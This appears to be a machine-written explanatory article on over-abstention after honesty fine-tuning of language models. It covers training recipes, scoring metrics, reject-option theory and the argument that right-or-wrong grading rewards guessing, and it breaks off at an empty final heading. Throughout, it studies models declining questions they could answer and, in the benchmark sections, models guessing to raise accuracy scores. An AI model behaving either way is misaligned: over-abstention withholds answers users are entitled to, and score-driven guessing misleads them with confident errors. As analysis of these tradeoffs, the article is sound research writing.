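# Over-abstention and lost helpfulness after honesty fine-tuning

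## What over-abstention is and how honesty fine-tuning works

Over-abstention occurs when a language model declines a question it would have answered correctly, usually with some version of "I don't know". It is a common side effect of honesty fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to answer what it knows and admit what it doesn't. This training reduces false answers, but it tends to eliminate some correct ones too.

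Honesty fine-tuning is meant to stop language models from hallucinating, or producing plausible falsehoods. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, from which it learns nearly all its factual knowledge, and then adjust its behavior in post-training. Neither stage guarantees that the output is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

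Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for guessing on grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help the score. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, point to ordinary fine-tuning. If every training example ends in a correct answer, including answers the model never learned in pretraining, the model learns to answer every time because it never sees an example of "I don't know".

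### The training methods involved

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on a much smaller set of examples than it was first trained on, chosen to change how it behaves. This adjusts the same numerical weights that store the model's facts and grammar, so training meant to change one behavior can also change others.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target response, and training raises the probability of that target. For a question q and a target of T tokens, training minimizes L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), the average negative log-probability of the target's tokens. This loss doesn't measure whether the target is true. If the target is "I don't know", training makes that response more likely after this question and after similar ones.

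In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from target responses. A scoring rule gives each response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more frequent. In one experiment with grade-school math problems, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer.

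A model's output is a set of probabilities from which software can draw repeatedly, so ten draws on the same question may give different answers. The share of correct answers roughly measures how well the model has learned the fact.

### The recipe

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an honesty fine-tuning procedure in full. The procedure starts with TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers, and Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta.

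1. The model answers each training question ten times, with random sampling switched on.
2. A program grades every response by checking whether the reference answer appears in it. On TriviaQA this crude test agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.
3. The question counts as known if the share of right answers reaches the label threshold. In their main experiments the threshold is 1.0, so all ten must be right.
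4. For a known question, one of the model's own correct responses becomes the target. For an unknown one, the target is a stock reply that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".
5. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the original model on these pairs, nearly 79,000 of them.

"Known" here describes how often the model answers a question correctly, because nobody can look up what a model knows. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that they use correct answers as a stand-in for knowledge. They assume that when a common model gets an ordinary trivia question wrong, it is more likely making something up than repeating a falsehood it had learned. That seems fair for trivia but much less so for popular misconceptions, where a model may give the same wrong answer every time. The labels also apply to only one model. A large model may easily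 answer a question that a small one gets wrong, so Cheng and colleagues build a new dataset for each model they train.

Other versions change the details. Zhang and colleagues ask each question only once, and in their main version the target keeps the reference answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe the general rule as computing a correctness score for each question, picking a threshold, and replacing the answer with "I don't know" when the score is below the threshold.

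Commercial developers use the idea too. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta took snippets of its pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, and sampled the model's answers. Llama 3 graded those answers against the snippet for correctness and informativeness. Llama 3 wrote a refusal as the training target only when its answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong.

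### Three outcomes and two errors

Such a model can respond to a factual question with a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. *KARL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for this task, tracks the share of each during training. Yang and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it contains a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with". Otherwise, they count it as right if it contains the reference answer and wrong if it doesn't.

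The model can fail by answering wrongly where it should have declined, or by declining where it should have answered. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes a model prone to the first failure as overly aggressive and one prone to the second as overly conservative. Cheng and colleagues borrow the "known unknowns" scheme to track both failures. The first word of each name refers to the model's apparent awareness and the second to its actual knowledge.

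| What the model does | Quadrant in Cheng and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | Known known | Helpful and true |
| Declines a question with the label "unknown" | Known unknown | Proper abstention |
| Answers wrongly | Unknown unknown | Hallucination |
| Declines a question with the label "known" | Unknown known | Over-abstention |

Over-abstentions are harder to spot than wrong answers. Anyone can check a wrong answer, but "I don't know" reads the same whether or not the model had the answer. To count over-abstentions, researchers need evidence of what the model would have said if it had answered. Yang and colleagues get it by running the same questions through the model before and after the training and looking for those that went from a right answer to an abstention.

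### One question, several labels

Suppose one training question is "Which city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics?" In ten tries, the model answers Stockholm eight times, London once and Antwerp once. Most people would say it more or less knows the answer.

In Cheng and colleagues' main setting, a question counts as known only if all ten of the model's responses are correct. A question with eight correct responses is therefore labelled "unknown", and the training target is the stock reply rather than any of the correct responses. Fine-tuning then pushes the model away from an answer it would usually have got right.

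Cheng and colleagues label their test questions by the same rule, so the scoring hides this loss. If the model declines a question like this one in the test set, the abstention counts as a success in the "known unknown" quadrant. Most such abstentions are lost answers in the everyday sense of over-abstention, but this measure counts none of them that way.

Other rules treat the same ten responses differently, so whether the model "knows" about Stockholm depends partly on a number that the researcher picked. In the method that Yang and colleagues call Absolute, run with a threshold of 0.1, the question is well above the cutoff for known, and a correct response becomes the target. Their Multisample method adds the question to the training data ten times, eight times with "Stockholm" and twice with "I don't know", which roughly matches the model's own odds. If the single try in Zhang and colleagues'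 method were a random draw, the question would have a one-in-five chance of being labeled unsure. Meta's rule would produce no refusal, because the responses are not consistently wrong.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use these labels, but setting the reward involves a similar choice. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. If the model has an 80% chance of getting the Stockholm question right, answering scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, which is better than abstaining. With a penalty of 9, the average drops to −1, and abstaining is better. Training can also make a model abstain more than the reward justifies. With a heavy penalty, the model in *Honesty Is a Race* declined even some problems that it had always solved before, where answering should have scored better than abstaining however large the penalty.

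Besides strict labels, Zhu and colleagues describe two other sources of lost answers in supervised fine-tuning. First, two questions that look nearly alike to the model can have opposite targets, and the model then also learns to say "I don't know" to the one it should answer. Second, during training the model becomes able to answer some questions that it got wrong at the start, but their targets are still "I don't know."

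### Ignorance and harm

Models also decline to answer for reasons other than ignorance. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer and distinguishes three grounds for it: a defect in the question (for example, it is ambiguous or nobody could know the answer), a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Here, "abstention" means only declining because the model does not know or is not sure. A model that declines for safety reasons to explain how to hack a voting machine is refusing rather than abstaining, regardless of what it knows.

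Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of prompts that illustrate the difference between these two kinds of refusal. Both prompts in a pair might ask how to find someone's phone number, but one is about a fictional person, so there is nothing to know, and the other is about a real person, so answering could violate their privacy. The replies can look much the same, and many papers call both "refusal" and any excess of either "over-refusal", which makes the literature easy to misread.

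The two also differ in how they are defined. As Yang and colleagues point out, people usually decide what counts as harmful, and a developer can write one policy for every model. What counts as unknown, however, depends on the particular model.

Safety training can also make a model decline too often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* defines a false refusal as declining to help when a plausible, safe response exists, and gives the example of a user who wants to steal the spotlight from a friend. Developers report false refusals separately from over-abstention. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, gives a rate of 88.9% for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and 81.5% for complying with harmless ones, but neither number measures whether the model declines trivia that it could answer. Son and colleagues and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026)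 both found that the internal signals for refusal and abstention partly overlap, so training aimed at one may well affect the other.

### Why lost answers matter

A language model that says "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues mention this model in passing and dismiss it as "degenerate" because it is no use as a model of language. It is also no use to anyone with a question. But it would get a perfect score on any test that counts only false statements, and a model that declines only some questions will look better on such a test with each one it declines.

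The loss can be large in recent models. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on 1,000 questions, letting them use both retrieved documents and their own memory. One of the models tested, Trust-Align 3B, had been fine-tuned to abstain better, which raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%. But it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that had an answer. Every configuration without such training attempted at least 78.7%, as did the only fine-tuned model outside the Trust-Align family.

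The fine-tuned model declined 395 answerable questions. The original model had answered 43.2% of them correctly, so about 170 correct answers were lost. The original model did not answer the other 225 or so correctly, so abstaining on those may have spared users some errors. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which varies by use.

Researchers study over-abstention in several ways. They use theory to work out when a model should answer, given its chance of being right and how bad an error would be. They run training experiments to measure what a given recipe does to a given model, and controlled comparisons to test whether the result beats simpler ways of withholding doubtful answers. They examine model internals for the signals behind an abstention. They also observe released models and their users outside the laboratory, though they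 often cannot see how the developer trained the model.

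## How studies score truthfulness against helpfulness

Suppose a base model answers 1,000 test questions, 600 correctly and 400 wrongly. Researchers fine-tune it for honesty and ask the same questions again, with these results:

| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 450 | 10 | 140 | 600 |
| Wrong | 30 | 130 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 480 | 140 | 380 | 1,000 |

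Wrong answers fell from 400 to 140, but right answers also fell, from 600 to 480. Whether this training counts as a success or a failure depends on which of the common scores a study uses.

The simplest measures come from selective classification, an older branch of machine learning. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pairs a function that predicts with one that accepts or rejects each input. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. The trained model answers 620 questions, so its coverage is 62%. It gets 140 wrong, so its risk is 140/620, or 22.6%, and its attempted-answer accuracy is 77.4%. The base model has 100% coverage and 40% risk.

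Accuracy and hallucination rate are both percentages of all 1,000 questions. Accuracy fell from 60% to 48%, and the hallucination rate fell from 40% to 14%.

### Before-and-after scores

The before-and-after comparison by Yang and colleagues shows how many of the 380 abstentions replaced a right answer, which none of these four numbers does. It tabulates the three possible outcomes before training against the same three afterwards, giving nine cells. The example fills only six because its base model never abstains.

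The over-conservativeness score is the most direct measure of over-abstention. It is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training that it declines afterward. Of the 600 questions the model answered correctly before training, the trained model declines 140, a score of 23.3%.

Their prudence score covers the questions that the base model did not get right, leaving out any that the trained model now does. It is the share of these that the trained model declines: 240/(240 + 130), or 64.9%. The honesty score averages the good side of both:

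honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness) = ½ × (0.649 + 0.767) = 0.71

The base model scores 0.5, and so does a model that declines everything, so 0.71 is less impressive than it looks.

The average also weights lost answers and correct abstentions unequally. One more lost answer lowers the honesty score by 1/1,200, while turning one more wrong answer into an abstention raises it by 1/740, so each such abstention makes up for about 1.6 lost answers. This ratio depends on the base model's accuracy. If the base model had got 900 questions right and 100 wrong, each such abstention would make up for about nine lost answers.

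Other studies use the same names for different quantities. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues' framework but labels each question in advance as one to answer or one to decline. A question might be labeled one to decline because it needs live prices or private data. The survey by Wen and colleagues also defines over-conservativeness by such labels. If all 1,000 questions in the example have answers, over-conservativeness by that definition is 380/1,000, or 38%, because all 380 abstentions count, including the 240 that replaced wrong answers.

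### What an abstention is worth

Any single score over all questions has to give an abstention some value between that of a wrong answer and that of a right one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that most studies set this value implicitly. Accuracy treats an abstention as equal to a wrong answer, while hallucination rate treats it as equal to a right one.

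A common compromise is accuracy minus hallucination rate. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in their reinforcement learning study *TruthRL*, write it as a weighted sum in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. They note that the weight on abstentions should depend on the use. In the example, the score rises from 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 before training to 0.48 − 0.14 = 0.34 after. If the scale is shifted so that an error scores 0, an abstention is worth half as much as a right answer.

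*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The base model's F-score is 0.60 and the trained model's is 0.593. Attempting one more question raises the score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score, so either model would benefit from answering when that chance is above about 30%.

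Zhu and colleagues propose the Truthful Helpfulness Score, or THS. They plot each model as a point, with its share of right answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other. The score compares the triangle formed by the origin, the base model and the trained model with the largest triangle possible, and it is negative when the trained model has a worse ratio of right to wrong than the base model. The geometry reduces to a short formula:

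THS = share right − share wrong × (base model's right answers ÷ base model's wrong answers)

For the example, this gives 0.48 − 0.14 × (600/400) = 0.27. Each error cancels 1.5 right answers. If the scores are rescaled so that an error is worth 0 and a right answer is worth 1, an abstention is worth 0.6, which is the base model's accuracy.

| Score | Base model | Trained model | Worth of an abstention (error = 0, right answer = 1) |
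|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.593 | about 0.30 |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 0 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 1 |

Training replaced a net 120 right answers and 260 wrong ones with 380 abstentions. That is a good trade if an abstention is worth more than 120/380 of a right answer, or about 0.32. Accuracy and the F-score give an abstention less credit than that, so the base model scores higher on those two metrics and the trained model scores higher on the other three.

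The choice of score also matters in real results. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Without honesty fine-tuning or access to documents, the model got 7.9% right and 76.7% wrong, for a score of −68.8 (right minus wrong). After a version of R-Tuning, it got 1.4% right and 2.1% wrong, for a score of −0.7, the best of the eight methods compared. It answered only 3.5% of the questions and got most of those wrong, and a model that never answered would have scored higher than all eight methods, at 0.

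That ranking makes sense if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who checks every answer might prefer the model without honesty fine-tuning.

The SimpleQA paper suggests giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for an error, with the penalty p stated openly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent score with a stated threshold t, equal to coverage × (attempted-answer accuracy − t). The trained model in the example scores 0.17 at t = 0.5, 0.015 at t = 0.75 and −0.078 at t = 0.9. A model that always abstains scores 0 at every threshold, so at t = 0.9 it beats the trained model, which still beats the base model's −0.30. Reporting several thresholds lets readers pick the one that fits their use.

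### Cases where scores rank models wrongly

Zhu and colleagues designed their score after finding faults in earlier ones. To show these faults, they start with a base model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, then construct four trained versions, each better than the last.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Honesty score | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.10 |
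| M2 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 0.794 | 0.15 |
| M3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| M4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

M2 gives as many right answers as M1 and five fewer wrong ones, but its honesty score is slightly lower. It declines 15 questions the base model got right, while M1 declines 10. M2 also correctly answers five questions the base model got wrong, but these add little to its honesty score. M3 and M4 tie even though M4 answers twice as many questions correctly. Yang and colleagues set prudence to 1 when there are no failed questions to measure it on, as is the case for M4.

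These are flaws in using the honesty score to rank models, though Yang and colleagues also report accuracy. They treat a right answer that turns wrong as forgetting rather than dishonesty, and use accuracy to measure that loss.

The case against some of the other scores is weaker. Wen and colleagues define effective reliability as right answers minus wrong answers, divided by all questions. Zhu and colleagues report 0.30 for M1 and 0.25 for M2, which is the wrong order, but the counts in the table give 0.10 and 0.15, which is the right order. The reported figures can be reproduced only by counting every answer to a question the base model got right as right, including the ten that M1 and M2 each now get wrong, and every answer to the other questions as wrong.

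THS ranks all four models correctly, but this is an easy test because each model gives at least as many right answers as the one before it, and no more wrong ones. Any score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones will get the order right. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy gives the same four scores as THS, because the base model is right exactly half the time.

Two models are harder to rank when one gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose the trained model from the first example, with 480 right and 140 wrong, is compared with a second model that has 550 right and 200 wrong. Which one scores higher on THS depends on the base model, even though their own replies stay the same. The first model scores higher, 0.27 to 0.25, if the base model had 600 right and 400 wrong, but the second scores higher, 0.35 to 0.34, if the base model had 500 right and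 500 wrong.

THS avoids the ranking mistakes of the honesty score, but it still gives errors a weight that nobody chose, and that weight changes with the test. In Zhu and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 8B, one error cancels out about 4.1 right answers on ARC-c, a multiple-choice science test, and about 0.7 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. A developer has no obvious reason to weight errors six times as heavily on the easier test.

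Researchers still use the THS. *FaithRL* (2026), for instance, illustrates it with a model that is more accurate than its baseline but scores −60%. The baseline's ratio can't show whether such a model is worse in practice.

### Comparing models at the same coverage

A model can also improve some scores without getting better at choosing which answers to withhold. Suppose software withholds half of the base model's answers at random. That leaves 300 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so the hallucination rate drops from 40% to 20%, but risk stays at 40%. Withholding 65% at random would lower the hallucination rate to 14%, matching the trained model, but would leave only 210 right answers, compared with the trained model's 480.

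Randomly withholding answers also raises accuracy minus hallucination rate if the model is wrong more often than right. Discarding a random half of the untrained model's answers on MuSiQue would raise its score from −68.8 to about −34.4. The honesty score and THS are more robust to this, since a base model that answers everything scores 0.5 and 0 respectively, and random withholding doesn't change those scores.

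Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) but also a lower accuracy (4.95% against 72%). Neither score shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be right 99% of the time on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

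To find out, researchers can vary how many questions the second model answers. They rank its answers using a confidence estimator, such as the probability the model assigned to each answer, then withhold those below a cutoff and record coverage and risk. Repeating this with cutoffs from strict to lenient traces a risk–coverage curve.

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk across all coverage levels:

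AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc, where r(c) is the risk at coverage c

With the base model from the first example, an estimator that ranks answers at random gives a flat line at 40% risk and an area of 0.40. A perfect estimator puts all 600 right answers ahead of the 400 wrong ones, so risk stays at zero up to 60% coverage and then climbs to 40%, for an area of about 0.09. Even perfect ranking can't bring the area to zero, because 400 of the model's 1,000 answers are wrong. AURC therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the estimator ranks its answers.

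An abstention-trained model usually has no adjustable cutoff, so it appears on the chart as a single point rather than a curve. To compare it fairly with another system, researchers set the other system's cutoff so that both answer the same share of questions (matched coverage), then compare risk. The idea comes from earlier work on selective classification. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes one version of the problem that fixes a target coverage and minimizes risk, and another that fixes the risk and maximizes coverage.

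Suppose the base model's 620 most confident answers contain 130 errors. Its risk at 62% coverage is then 21.0%, lower than the trained model's 22.6%. A simple confidence cutoff on the base model would therefore have worked better than honesty fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning improved every score in the table except accuracy and the F-score.

A result at matched coverage holds only at that coverage level, and a weak confidence estimator makes the trained model look good by comparison. The trained model's lower risk may also come from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

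### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs neither a confidence estimator nor a base model. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline harder questions, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to difficulty.

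One method estimates the correlation between a model's tendency to decline a question and its tendency to get that question wrong. In the first pass, the model may answer or decline. In the second, a new prompt forces it to answer the questions it declined. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model declined it and whether its answer was wrong. A statistical model based on the normal distribution estimates the correlation from the four counts.

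If the forced answers in the first example match the base model's answers, the 380 declined questions split into 240 wrong and 140 right, and the 620 answered questions split into 140 wrong and 480 right. These counts give a Refusal Index of about 0.58.

Pan and colleagues used four prompts to make five models more or less cautious on SimpleQA. The index varied much less than other scores. Its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for the F-score, though for Gemma 3 12B the index's figure was 23%. They also sampled each question 100 times to estimate how likely a model was to decline it, and the index agreed well with a measure based on those samples. This supports using the index to measure how well a model chooses which questions to decline.

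The index measures lost answers less reliably than a before-and-after comparison, because it relies on what the model says after training. Suppose fine-tuning damaged the model's memory, so that it can give only 100 of the 140 lost answers when forced to reply. The index would rise to about 0.70, although users would see the same replies as they would without the damage. A before-and-after comparison would still count all 140 answers as lost.

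### What counts as known, and as an abstention

All of these measures depend on judgments about individual replies, which are less reliable than they appear in the formulas. Yang and colleagues test each model without random sampling, so each question gets a single response. A question that the base model would get right 55% of the time with sampling may be counted entirely in the "right" row or entirely in the "wrong" row.

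Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of what a model knows, but whether a question counts as known can then depend on the number of samples. For one baseline, Wei and colleagues draw 256 responses to each training question and label it unknown only if none is correct. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly on each try will give at least one correct response about 92% of the time in 256 tries, but only about 10% of the time in ten. Most such questions therefore count as known under this rule, even though a user who asks once will almost never get the right answer.

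*Inside-Out* (2025) found questions for which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts but ranked it above every wrong candidate when given the options. Declining such a question counts as over-abstention if "known" means that the model can recognize the answer, but not if it means that the model can produce it. The second meaning matters more for users who ask a question without supplying possible answers.

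The prompt can change the results more than the training does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, with a prompt that stated how answers would be scored. Adding one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Researchers who use different prompts before and after training could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the training.

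Researchers also have to decide what counts as an abstention. Moon compared a language model that judged the whole reply with a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, the language model counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. On a random sample of 240 replies, the language model agreed with human-checked labels 97.1% of the time. The program, which also graded correctness by simple matching, agreed 83.8% of the time. Keyword matching is common in this field and takes little compute, but it can miss most of a model's abstentions.

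Yang and colleagues found that models occasionally say they don't know and then give the right answer. Such a reply counts as an abstention in the study's prudence and over-conservativeness scores but as a right answer in its accuracy figure.

These problems remain when methods are compared at the same number of abstentions. Moon compared the questions that models declined with an equal number selected using P(True), a confidence estimate obtained by asking the model whether its own answer is correct. Averaged over the 12 versions, the share of abstentions that gave up a right answer was 6.8 percentage points higher for the models' own choices than for P(True). Moon could repeat the comparison with the simpler grader for only four versions, and the change of grader widened their average gap from 9.7 to 29.6 points. Two ways of handling answers that had changed between prompts also moved the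 12-version average, one to 1.3 points and the other to 14.8.

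## Theory of when a model should answer

Any score that puts a value on abstention also implies a rule for when to abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0, and the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p > λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 0.5 for an error penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. A model should therefore answer only if it would be right more than λ times for every time it is wrong.

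C. K. Chow worked out the rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Later work, such as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), often assigns a loss of 1 to an error, c to a rejection and 0 to a right answer. The system should then reject when its best guess has a probability of 1 − c or less. This rule matches the version with a penalty of λ for errors when c = 1/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 3 treats an abstention as a quarter as bad as an error.

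### What the rule gives up

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions in five groups of 200, and its chance of being right is 95% in the first group, 85% in the second, then 70%, 40% and 10%. If it answers everything, it gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Chow's rule gives these results:

| Error penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Right answers given up | Score | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
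| 0 | 0 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 360 | 40 | 240 | 240 | −600 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 190 | 10 | 410 | 100 | −3,000 |

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly gives up many right answers. At a penalty of 3, it declines the group of questions it has a 70% chance of answering correctly, which loses 140 right answers but avoids 60 wrong ones. Avoiding errors therefore requires some over-abstention, and lost answers indicate a fault in the training only if there are more of them than the chosen penalty justifies.

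A developer who can't put a number on the penalty can set a maximum risk or a minimum coverage instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy: answer the questions with the lowest chance of error, up to some cutoff, and if necessary choose at random among those exactly at the cutoff. In the example, a maximum risk of 10%, a minimum coverage of 40% and a penalty of 3 all select the first two groups. Unlike a threshold of 0.9, a maximum risk of 10% lets the model answer the second group, which has a 15% chance of error, because the first group brings the average down to 10%.

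All of this assumes that the system has the correct value of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If a model estimates 90% for answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will answer under the rule at a penalty of 3, for an average score of −0.2. Moving the cutoff can fix this, but only if the estimates rank the questions correctly, because Franc and colleagues' strategy depends only on that ranking and a suitable cutoff.

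### The threshold behind an abstention reward

Reinforcement learning studies often fix the reward for an error at −1 and choose a reward a for abstaining. Answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining when

p > (1 + a)/2

The common choice of a = 0, which Wei and colleagues use in *TruthRL*, therefore sets the threshold at one half. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point this out in *TIAR* and describe an alternative by Wu and colleagues, in which the user states a risk level t and an abstention earns 2t − 1. Putting that into the formula gives a threshold of t. Raising a to 0.5 has the same effect as an error penalty of 3, and raising it to 0.8 has the same effect as a penalty of 9.

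Pan, Zhao and colleagues object that a fixed threshold treats all questions as equally difficult. They derive an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, with p estimated from the model's own attempts at the question, and apply it as a correction during training. But Chow's rule already accounts for difficulty, because a hard question has a low p. Their reward also leaves the threshold at one half, because 1 − 2p exceeds the expected reward for answering, 2p − 1, only when p is below one half. It does double the difference in reward between answering and abstaining, which may strengthen the training signal.

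The same conversion works for the scores used to compare models. If an error scores 0 and a right answer scores 1, the threshold for answering equals the score for an abstention. On this scale, the Truthful Helpfulness Score values an abstention at the base model's accuracy, so that accuracy is the threshold.

These formulas give the best choice for each question, but training may not find it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, training on a reward that penalizes errors can drive a model toward declining every question.

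### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so its confidence threshold is 0 and a model should always answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always earns nothing.

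They then examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates chat replies on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" may score a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors scores a 5 or 6.

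*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the argument and includes a case where the model that guesses more has higher accuracy. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told in the prompt that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. This change added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. As a group, GPT-5-mini's earlier abstentions were therefore worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.1 times the credit for a right one.

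In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a confidence target to the questions in existing benchmarks. The model would be told in the prompt to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This reverses Chow's rule by deriving the penalty from the threshold. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.) Some national exams, such as India's JEE and older versions of the SAT, have had similar penalties that students were told about.

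If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses more does better when the penalty is low, and one that abstains more does better when it is high, so developers can argue over which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess at t = 0, abstain more at t = 0.9, and potentially do best at both.

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether a simple way of reducing hallucination would raise models' scores when the penalty for errors was stated. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if the answers differed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. With the rules stated and an error penalty of 1, it raised every score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty,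 the models instead picked the better of their two answers and never abstained, which also helped.

### Objections and replies

The proposal's main weakness is that, as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A benchmark with no stated penalty is closer to ordinary use, and could test whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be. They reply that such a benchmark would have to score the harm of each error, which is hard to assess. A benchmark with a stated threshold therefore tests whether a model can follow a threshold, but not whether it can choose a sensible one.

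Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is, so greater accuracy alone won't eliminate hallucinations, as some people expect it to. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Critics can also point out that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since errors differ in seriousness and a useful reply may hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues accept this and defend three categories only as an improvement on two. They have a better answer to the objection that hallucination benchmarks already exist. A few specialized tests can't outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing, so they want to change how the prominent ones are scored.

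The proof also isn't enough to support the argument about real models, because it shows how to get the highest score on a test but not how much the pursuit of such scores shaped any particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so benchmark accuracy can't be the only thing developers consider. Stating a penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will take it into account, either. Without the consistency check, all four models in the 2026 experiment scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

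### How a label threshold sets an answering threshold

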